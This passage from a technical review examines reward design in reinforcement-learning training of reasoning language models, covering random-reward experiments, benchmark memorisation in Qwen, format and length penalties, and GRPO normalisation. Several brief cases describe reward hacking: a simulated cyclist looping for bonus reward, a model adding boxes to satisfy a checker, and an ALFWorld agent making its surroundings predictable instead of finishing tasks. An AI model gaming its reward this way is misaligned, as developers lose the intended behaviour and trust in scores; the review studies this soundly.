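where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns about 0.90 and an answer of 150 earns 0.25. This is partial credit, of the kind that supporters of added rewards recommend when successes are rare. An experiment that people often cite to show that only correctness matters therefore depended on a shaped reward to work.

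Wu and colleagues go too far when they also claim that their results rule out mathematical strength as an explanation. They reason that a strong model should have gained from random rewards on clean problems too, but long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH500 in more than its novelty. A model might have habits that help with competition problems but not with multiplying fractions.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after it was trained with spurious rewards. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training with rewards for wrong answers continued, the perplexity of MATH500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Qwen's results are what one would expect if it were learning to retrieve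 stored answers directly.

Yan and colleagues next copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. In Qwen, the results suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to its output. The same procedure recovered almost nothing in Llama. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated questions by amplifying or damping particular neurons in those layers, which is better evidence of cause than the perplexity curves.

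Their selection of questions weakens the case somewhat. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question the model had learned to solve without recalling the answer. Memorization also doesn't explain all their results. Accuracy rose slightly on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench too, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to lay out its answers better or had begun to use abilities it already had.

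### Following one model through pretraining

The Qwen experiments compare models that differ in size, data and design, so it is hard to tell which features of the starting model matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single model, OLMo-2-7B. Its developers released checkpoints from pretraining, which used mostly web text, and from mid-training, a later phase with more carefully chosen and task-focused data. Mao and colleagues trained these checkpoints for 500 steps on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, once with rewards based on correctness and once with rewards assigned by coin toss.

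They describe three stages. After 34 billion tokens, early in pretraining, the model was "dormant" and gained 0.4 points on average from correct rewards and 0.5 from random ones. By 3,896 billion tokens, near the end of pretraining, it was "receptive". It started at only 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards, but 4.3 from random ones. Five billion tokens into mid-training, it was "autodidactic", or self-taught. It started at 13.5% and now gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards.

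These numbers are better evidence that the starting model matters than anything in the Qwen experiments. The same correct reward barely raised accuracy at one checkpoint and raised it by 79.5 points at another. Accuracy before training didn't predict the difference, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. But the checkpoint that gained 79.5 points is equally good evidence that rewards matter, because correct rewards raised its accuracy by 75 points more than random rewards did.

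In the self-taught stage, random rewards either worked very well or did next to nothing, depending on luck. Four of the eight random-reward runs at that checkpoint finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. For the average to be 40.3%, the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The stage also didn't last. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. That may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in the finished OLMo2-7B.

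Mao and colleagues next asked whether the later checkpoint did better only because it wrote better responses, as Chen and colleagues' explanation would suggest. They saved responses from the last pretraining checkpoint and from the first mid-training one, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Each pair of learners saw identical responses with identical rewards. There were 16 runs for each combination:

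| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Gain in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | +7.0 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | +66.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | +11.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | +43.5 |

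The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains. The best runs make the difference look far larger than it usually was. In the second row, one run reached 80% and accounts for nearly all of the average gain, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each. The last row shows a broader effect, but the mid-training checkpoint there learned from its own responses, which may have suited it better.

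Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for what these experiments measure. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B, it is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{A}\; \mathbb{E}\left[J\big(A_B(\theta_0)\big)\right]$$

Here A is any training method from an agreed set, J is accuracy on the task, and the expectation averages over random variation between runs. Reachability is the best average accuracy that any allowed method can achieve. If the allowed methods never use an answer key, any improvement must come from what the model already has and what the prompts contain. Under this definition, mean gains deserve more attention than the best runs, because choosing the best of 16 runs by test score uses the answer key.

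In a final experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of each maths problem with random tokens and trained a mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. One version kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. They ran each version 32 times, starting from 20.5% accuracy on real problems. With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every check.

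A model can't practise arithmetic on gibberish, but it can practise responding as if it were solving a maths problem, with steps and a final answer in the right place. Mao and colleagues allow that the improvement may be superficial, and that the model may just learn to produce more reliably what it could already produce some of the time. Even so, these gains can't come from memorised answers, because the test problems were new. Memorisation explains Qwen's results on MATH500 well but OLMo's results on new problems poorly. The broader explanation that fits both is that random rewards sometimes strengthen a dominant habit, which helps if the model's training happened to make that habit a good one.

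The training questions influence which habits the model uses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Training on the maths problems improved its maths, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but training on the chatbot prompts barely improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject. It still shows that starting with a strong maths model isn't enough for random rewards to help.

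### What this means for testing an added reward

The strongest version of the view that the starting model matters more is that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the model already shows. Clay and colleagues tested this claim on a toy task in which the model had to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation was rewarded, Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. With a reward for getting closer to the quotation, measured by the number of edits needed, models could learn behaviour they had almost never shown. This reward gives the model a lot of information about the target, as a reference derivation does in AbstRaL, and real tasks rarely offer anything so precise, but here changing the reward clearly overcame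 the limits of the starting model.

Rewards therefore matter and still need careful design, but the random-reward results are a reason to distrust much of the evidence for particular designs. Suppose a developer adds a step-level reward, trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and sees MATH500 accuracy rise 27 points above the starting model's. In Shao and colleagues' setup, that gain would be 5.6 points larger than the gain from random rewards and 2.1 points smaller than the gain from a correctness reward alone. With 500 questions and accuracy near 78%, the standard error of a single score is also about 1.9 points, so the two-point differences that separate many recipes could easily be noise.

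This has already happened to published methods. Shao and colleagues retested two that had done well on Qwen models: test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and one-shot reinforcement learning, which trains on a single example. Both again produced strong gains on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did little for Llama and OLMo. The problem affects evidence for correctness-only training as much as evidence for added reward terms, so the Mistral and Llama runs in SimpleRL-Zoo are more informative than its Qwen runs.

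Shao and colleagues recommend comparing any new reward with random and format-only rewards, and testing it on models with different pretraining. A random reward shows what the training procedure does when the reward carries no information. A format-only reward shows how much the model gains from putting its answer where the verifier can find it, which was 13.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The untrained model also needs to be tested with the best prompt the developer can find. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training was recovery of that lost accuracy.

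The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of controls. Questions written or generated after the model's training data cutoff would have exposed most of the spurious gains immediately. Experiments also need to average over several seeds, because half of the random-reward runs on one OLMo checkpoint produced large gains and half produced none.

A developer can use the same idea to test a single added term. The developer leaves the correctness reward unchanged and shuffles the added term's scores among the responses in each group, so the scores keep their size and spread but have no connection to the responses that receive them. If the model does as well with shuffled scores, what the term was supposed to measure did not contribute to the gain.

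## What a correctness-only run still contains

Developers who reward only correctness still choose a prompt, a rule for extracting answers, a maximum length, a loss function and a set of questions. Any of these can favour one layout or length over another. Two teams that both reward only correctness may therefore train their models towards different layouts or lengths, and a team that adds a format reward or a length penalty may only be strengthening an effect that its setup already had.

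### The prompt and the answer extractor

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* has no format reward, but its verifier checks only the text inside the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them receives no reward.

A condition ranks responses differently from a bonus or a penalty:

| Rule | Correct, right layout | Correct, wrong layout | Wrong, right layout | Wrong, wrong layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, lenient extractor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
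| Correctness, strict extractor (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus an equal format reward (R1-Zero) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict format penalty (tested in SimpleRL-Zoo) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The R1-Zero row applies only if the verifier can find the answer when the reasoning tags are missing. Even then, the accuracy reward depends on format, because *DeepSeek-R1* requires maths answers in a specified form, such as inside a box.

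Suppose a group has two correct answers inside the tags, two correct answers outside them, and four wrong answers. With a lenient extractor, GRPO gives all four correct responses an advantage of +1. With a strict one, the two correct responses inside the tags get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, including the two correct ones outside the tags. A strict extractor therefore discourages some correct reasoning, which is Zeng and colleagues' objection to format penalties, but it never ranks a correct answer below a wrong one.

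The bonus can also teach the layout when every answer in a group is wrong, which the condition can't do. StepFun didn't need the bonus because its prompt made the layout common from the start.

Zeng and colleagues also removed the format requirement from some of their prompts. Their stronger models had to put the final answer in a box, but Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models were asked only to reason step by step. In preliminary runs, the longer prompt had made weak models write a lot of irrelevant text early in training, which destabilized training.

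The wording of the prompt can matter more than any reward term would. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. But Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer the question at all with R1-Zero's template. The 0.0% comes from a single attempt per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, so it may still succeed occasionally when it samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can rebuild the ability that a mismatched template destroys, but the run starts with far fewer successes to learn from.

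Verifiers also differ in how much variation they accept. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another audit, of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected for their language, formatting or notation. Each such rejection works like an unintended format penalty, and models respond to it. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned to add a box to its answers because the checker then accepted them.

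### The length limit

Because a truncated response normally scores as wrong, the limit acts as a length penalty that starts all at once at the cutoff.

The length cutoff also affects how a model writes below it, because a model can't control its length exactly. Suppose a careful method is right 80% of the time when it has room to finish, but 30% of attempts run over the limit, regardless of whether they would have been right. The method then earns credit 56% of the time. A quicker method that always finishes and is right 65% of the time earns more, so training favours it, even though the careful method is more accurate without a limit.

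In JustRL, responses shrank with no length penalty, but the paper lists its 16,000-token context, which leaves 15,000 tokens for the response, as its method of length control. The starting model's responses already averaged half that length, and Yang's analysis found that it often failed to finish. Responses probably shrank partly because the model learned to avoid the cutoff. When the MiniCPM team used the same recipe with a limit of 128,000 tokens, responses grew instead, although that team also trained a different model.

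When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers allowed 32,768 tokens per response until step 8,200 of 10,400, then raised the limit to 65,536. Response length and accuracy both jumped at that step. Part of the jump may have required no learning, since responses that the old limit would have cut off could now finish. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a slower change in a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. After the team raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens over 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

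Developers can use a length limit deliberately, much as others use a scheduled length penalty. The follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), rewards only correctness throughout and starts with a stage limited to 8,000 tokens. During that stage, the average response fell from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. The next stage, with a limit of 16,000, raised accuracy to 56.7%. A model that skipped the short stage reached 51.8%. The first model's extra training probably doesn't explain the gap, because extending the short stage from 1,200 steps to 2,300 brought no further benefit after the second stage. More likely, as the team suggests, the tight limit taught the model to reason concisely, which left it room for harder problems later.

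Sometimes the model itself limits response length. Of the ten base models that Zeng and colleagues trained, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not write longer responses as it improved. It can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, while the general limit in the study was 8,192. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training problems may also have been too easy for this model to need longer reasoning.

### Whether to count truncated responses as wrong

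Some teams leave truncated responses out of the update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for them. This technique, called overlong filtering or masking, gave DAPO its first six points of improvement.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares the two treatments at four limits. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially ran over, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did slightly better when truncated responses counted as wrong:

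| Test, after training with a 32,000-token limit | Truncated responses masked | Truncated responses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The AIME differences are small relative to the noise, since a single AIME 2024 score in this setup has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The pattern across the four limits is more convincing. In *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and its base version, where masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000.

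Liu, Liu and colleagues examined the responses that the length limit cut off. At 8,000 tokens, many were cut off partway through sensible reasoning. At 20,000, more of them were repetitive or failed to end. Marking cut-off responses wrong therefore discourages rambling, but it also penalizes good reasoning, especially at the shorter limit.

By that account, the token limit matters less than how many of the truncated responses were heading toward a correct answer. This would help explain why another project, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens, an exception that *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* mentions. It would also explain why the effect changed between the Nvidia team's stages, which differed in their questions and in how much prior training the model had, as well as in their token limits.

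### How the loss treats length

The reward determines each response's advantage, but the loss function determines how that advantage is spread over the tokens. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. For a response of |oᵢ| tokens with advantage Aᵢ, each token's weight in the update is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Take a group in which two of eight responses are correct:

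| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

This version of GRPO divides by response length, so each token of a wrong 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty that a token of a wrong 1,000-token response gets. If the model pads a failed attempt with 9,000 tokens of repetition, it dilutes the penalty on every token. Among correct responses, tokens in short ones are reinforced more strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the method favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their experiments, it stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer and maintained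 accuracy.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that some of the growth in response length that people read as deeper reasoning could come from the bias from dividing by length. This is a useful warning for anyone who copied the original GRPO formula, but it may not apply to R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such division.

A team can also introduce the bias unintentionally. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by response length, though PPO's formula does not. The library verl, however, gave every token in the group equal weight by default when Zeng and colleagues used it for GRPO. JustRL also used verl's default, so it probably had the same weighting.

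Tang and colleagues blamed equal weighting for runaway length in Ring-Zero. Their fix was to average within each response, which Liu, Chen and colleagues blame for long wrong answers. Both can be right, because averaging favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. It should therefore restrain length when a model mostly succeeds, as Ring-Zero's did on easy questions, and encourage length when a model mostly fails. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that the better choice depends on the model. Equal weighting worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while averaging within responses usually worked better for the version that had already been trained further.

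Two other settings can penalize length more directly. One is PPO's discount factor, which reduces the credit a token receives for a later reward. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the first token gets 82% of the reward in a correct 2,000-token response and 37% in a correct 10,000-token response. StepFun found that discount factors below 1 shortened responses and limited performance, so Open-Reasoner-Zero uses 1.

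The other is the KL term, which PPO usually subtracts from the reward at every token. These deductions add up over a response. If the average deduction were 0.00005 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.05 and one of 10,000 would lose 0.5. DeepSeek's researchers note that this may keep responses from growing longer. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead.

### Which questions carry a signal

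A model learns about length from a question only when its short and long responses to that question earn different scores. If four short responses are right and four long ones hit the length limit, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1. If the short ones are wrong because they skipped a necessary step and the long ones are right, the long ones get +1 and the short ones −1. A correctness reward can therefore make responses shorter or longer, depending on which kind of question is more common in the training set.

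Zeng and colleagues' experiment with difficulty levels supports this. Qwen2.5-7B's responses were shorter when it was trained on easier problems, and training on the easiest set left them shorter than they had been before training.

Most teams choose questions partly by solve rate. StepFun did so for Open-Reasoner-Zero before training and again near the end. After 1,100 steps, it selected about 13,000 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those alone for the last 100 steps. At a solve rate of 3 in 64, a group of eight responses has a 32% chance of containing a success, while the groups of 64 that StepFun used have a 95% chance. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* also keeps only about 2,500 hard problems for its 24,000-token stage. Neither team added a reward for long reasoning, but both ended training on hard problems, which tend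 to require it.

JustRL is the exception because it doesn't filter problems by difficulty before or during training. But GRPO's update still excludes any group of answers that all get the same score. If about half of all groups were excluded this way, as He and colleagues assume in their compute comparison, the model learned from only about half of the data at a time, and that half changed during training without anyone choosing it.

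### Explicit terms and implicit constraints

| Run | Terms added to correctness | Layout | Length | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Format reward | Prompt describes the tags; maths answers need a set form | Limit of 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | No maths proofs |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | Prompt opens the reasoning tag; no credit outside the answer tags | No discount and no KL term | Filtered by solve rate; hardest ones last |
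| SimpleRL-Zoo | None | Prompt asks only the stronger models for a box | Limit of 8,192 tokens; equal weight per token | Difficulty matched to each model |
| JustRL | None | Prompt asks for a box; strict verifier | Limit of 15,000 tokens per response | No filtering |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | None | Rule-based answer check | Limit raised from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens; truncated responses masked in early stages | Easy ones removed in later stages |
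| DAPO | Length penalty | Same verifier as JustRL | Limit of 20,480 tokens; equal weight per token | Groups with identical scores discarded |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Zero both made layout affect the score, which resolves their apparent disagreement about whether a model needs a reward for format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's success shows that a model doesn't need a separate format bonus when its prompt already produces the layout and its verifier requires it, but not that a model will learn a layout that has no effect on its score.

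JustRL and DAPO both penalise length, though they seem to disagree about whether to, and they differ in where the penalty starts. When He and colleagues added a penalty over the last 4,000 tokens before the limit, they moved the start of an existing penalty from about 15,000 tokens to about 11,000 and made it gradual. The fall in accuracy is evidence against penalising length that early in that run, but it is little evidence of how the model would have done with no pressure on length at all. R1-Zero's growing responses are also compatible with JustRL's shrinking ones, since R1-Zero had a token limit at least twice as high and did not start from a model that was already long-winded.

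People still disagree about whether the reward should rank some wrong answers above others. A strict extractor, a length limit and the choice of questions can change which correct answers earn credit, but they can't rank wrong answers. That requires an added reward, such as one for layout, brevity or a good intermediate step. Supporters think this helps a model that rarely succeeds, while opponents think it shifts training away from getting the answer right.

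To isolate the effect of a format bonus, researchers would need a base model that doesn't already use the layout and a lenient answer extractor in both runs, so that only the bonus rewards the layout. Zeng and colleagues' ablation comes closest, but it tested a harsh penalty instead of a bonus. To isolate the effect of a length penalty, they would need a length limit that almost no response reaches, the same loss and questions in both runs, and a final test that allows responses long enough for either model to finish. He and colleagues' ablation could be repeated this way, though the MiniCPM team's experience suggests that the run without a penalty would take much more compute.

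## Whether an added term speeds learning or changes the goal

An added reward can help a model reach the same goal sooner, or it can slightly change the goal. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before they trained language models to reason. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a seemingly reasonable extra reward to help it learn to ride towards a destination. Instead, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

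### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of added reward that can't have this effect. It depends on the learner's state, which for a language model is the question plus everything written so far. A potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state, such as a guess at how promising it looks. For moving from state s to state s′, the learner earns

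$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that, whatever numbers the potential assigns, the best policy (way of choosing what to do) without the added reward is still the best with it. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe in every task.

The proof works by cancellation. Over a run of T steps, the added rewards sum to

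$$F(s_0, s_1) + \gamma F(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1}, s_T) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When each F is replaced with its definition, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the starting state fixes before the learner acts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, even that of a cyclist who rides in circles, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

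Such a reward can still affect how quickly the learner improves. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with better or worse estimates of how valuable each state is. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it down because the learner has to correct the poor estimates.

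### Why GRPO cancels these rewards

Nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, according to the survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Suppose the potential is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, with zero assigned to the finished response. Here are two three-step responses to a question that the model solves 30% of the time:

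| | Potential before each step | Added reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | +0.3, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Second response | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | +0.2, +0.4, −0.9 | −0.3 |

One response makes a mistake in its second step and the other improves steadily, but the added rewards total −0.3 for both. When GRPO compares whole responses, it subtracts the group mean, which cancels the −0.3. The standard deviation is also unchanged, so the update is the same as it would be without the added rewards.

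Potential-based rewards can make a difference only if different parts of a response receive different credit. One way to do this is to give each token the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards. A token in a step that starts from state s then receives R − Φ(s), where R is the correctness reward. If the second response is correct, the tokens in its three steps receive 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. If the first is wrong, they receive −0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, so the step with the mistake receives the largest penalty.

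Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic made the same calculation possible, with the critic's prediction as the potential Φ. Subtracting Φ(s) doesn't change the average direction of the update, because nothing the model writes after s can affect Φ(s). A good estimate only makes the update less noisy.

GRPO can also separate good steps from bad ones without a potential when several responses to a question begin with the same words. The shared opening receives credit from all of those responses, so its net credit depends on how well the responses did on average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this amounts to step-level credit and finds that responses often share openings in practice.

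### Rewards that remain in the total

Format and length terms don't cancel in this way. A format point stays in the total reward of only the responses with the right layout. To make the term potential-based, a developer would have to subtract the point at the end of the response, and GRPO would then no longer reward the layout.

Bonuses for good steps can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which solutions score best, and that a bonus given at every step can favour longer solutions. If a model received 0.05 each time it checked its work, 20 checks would add up to as much reward as a correct answer.

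The theorem doesn't cover every reward that is claimed to satisfy it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to judge the quality of reasoning and used its score to adjust the reward for correct answers. With their settings, a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the score, and a wrong answer earns 0. Their proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged uses a potential that equals the quality score at the end of a correct response, when it should be zero, so the score remains in the total reward. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text so far doesn't determine.

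The difference matters whenever quality and accuracy conflict. A way of reasoning that is right 70% of the time but gets the lowest quality score has an average reward of 0.56, while one that is right 60% of the time with the highest score averages 0.60. Training would therefore favour the less accurate one.

In practice, the quality score seems to have helped, raising average maths and science scores across three models by 2.0 to 3.9 points over a correctness reward alone. The gains were largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they don't depend on peculiarities of Qwen models. A reward that the theorem doesn't cover can still improve accuracy if the qualities it rewards rarely conflict with correctness.

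### When an added term competes with correctness

If a model can reach its highest possible accuracy while earning the full added bonus, then the best policy under the combined reward is also as accurate as possible, however large the bonus is. A less accurate policy would earn less for correctness and could not earn a larger bonus.

Layout rewards usually fit this description, because putting an answer in a box barely affects whether it is correct. But training may still fail to reach the best policy. In SimpleRL-Zoo, a model could avoid the strict format penalty and still be fully accurate, yet Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when trained with that penalty.

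Length competes with correctness whenever longer reasoning is more accurate. Suppose a model has a long method that uses 12,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time, and a short one that uses 4,000 tokens and is right 25% of the time. The average rewards depend on how the developer penalises length:

| Reward | Long method | Short method |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 off every long response | 0.20 | 0.25 |
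| 0.1 off correct long responses only | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Deducting 0.1 from every long response gives the short, less accurate method a higher average reward than the long one. If the deduction applies only to correct long responses, the long method keeps the higher average, because it is correct, and therefore penalized, only 30% of the time.

Limiting the penalty to correct answers helps most on hard questions. In this example, penalizing every long response reverses the ranking once the penalty exceeds 0.05, while penalizing only the correct ones reverses it above 0.167. If the two methods were right 90% and 85% of the time, the thresholds would be nearly the same, at 0.05 and 0.056.

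An added term can change the goal even when every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one. If correct long responses lose 0.2, a long correct answer still earns 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0, but the long method's average reward falls to 0.24, which is below the short method's.

Published length penalties differ in whether they apply to wrong answers. Among those listed by Li, Lou and colleagues, the penalties in DAPO and Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, do. In their own runs, adding a length term that applied regardless of correctness reduced the task reward at every weight they tried, and training with the Kimi k1.5 penalty collapsed.

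Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, designed a length term that applies only to correct answers and fades as responses get longer. A correct answer of ℓ tokens earns

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}}$$

where γ is an exponent here, not the discount factor. With α at 4 and γ at 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.28 at 200 tokens, 1.14 at 800, 1.06 at 4,000 and 1.04 at 12,000. The long method in the example would average 0.31 and the short one 0.27, so the more accurate method still wins. On easy questions with short answers, the pressure to be brief is much stronger.

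They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K with this reward. On the GSM8K test, the model's average response shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, responses shrank from 12,816 tokens to 9,056, while accuracy went from 54.7% to 55.7%, a difference of less than one question. The model lost accuracy on GSM8K, where the term put the most pressure on length, as the formula would suggest.

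### How a small weight can have a large effect

A developer who worries that an added term will compete with correctness might give it a very small weight. GRPO can cancel the effect of that small weight when it divides by the standard deviation.

If a group contains eight wrong answers, four of them well formatted, and good formatting earns a bonus of 0.01, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.005. The well-formatted answers get an advantage of (0.01 − 0.005) / 0.005 = +1, and the others get −1. A bonus of 1 or 0.0001 would give the same advantages. When correctness doesn't vary within a group, the added term alone determines the update.

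The weight keeps its meaning in a group with both right and wrong answers. The table compares the eight wrong answers with a group that has two correct, well-formatted answers and six wrong ones, half of them well formatted:

| Group | Bonus | Wrong answers with good and bad format, after dividing | The same answers without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
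| All wrong | 0.01 | +1 and −1 | +0.005 and −0.005 |
| Two correct | 0.01 | −0.57 and −0.59 | −0.246 and −0.256 |

With the division, a bonus of 0.01 widens the gap between good and bad format nearly 90 times as much in the all-wrong group as in the mixed one. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general rule that the added term's weight cancels in any group whose answers all earn the same answer reward, as long as the added term varies, and generally doesn't cancel in mixed groups. The small constant in GRPO's denominator is typically one millionth, so it makes little difference unless the bonus is about that small.

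This takeover effect matters most when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because groups of all-wrong or all-right responses are then common. A format term's influence fades once every response has the right layout, but a length term can keep its influence for the whole run because responses nearly always differ in length.

This may explain a result from Li, Lou and colleagues, who tested a length penalty on correct answers only, at two weights. Accuracy on MATH500 was 87.2% with plain GRPO, 76.0% with a weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2. On the much harder AIME 2024, all three models scored about 41%. The researchers say the penalty favours shallow reasoning on easier tests. If they used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the weight would have cancelled out in groups with only correct answers, so either weight would have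 pushed the model towards brevity at full strength. Such groups are most common on easy questions.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect directly with Qwen3 models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step, the model predicted what it would observe next and earned a reward for improving on its previous prediction. These rewards had a weight of 0.1 and could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, while completing the task earned 10.

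Every run that kept this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation failed. In ALFWorld, the model learned to make its surroundings perfectly predictable and stopped completing tasks. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, success rates ended at 1%, 0% and 1%. When Wang removed only that division, the model did about as well as with no added reward.

The prediction reward has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the theorem's guarantee didn't apply because the potential depended on the model's own predictions, which the theorem doesn't allow. The training code also treated each step as a separate sample, so a division step in the code amplified the individual rewards before they could cancel. Removing the division made the reward harmless but didn't make the model better at the task.

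### What developers lose without the division

Without the division, a weight of 0.01 has one hundredth of the effect of a weight of 1 in an all-wrong group. This is safer, but it can make a useful term too weak. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The correct format appeared in 76.3% of responses with the division and in none without it, although average accuracy was only about one point lower without it.

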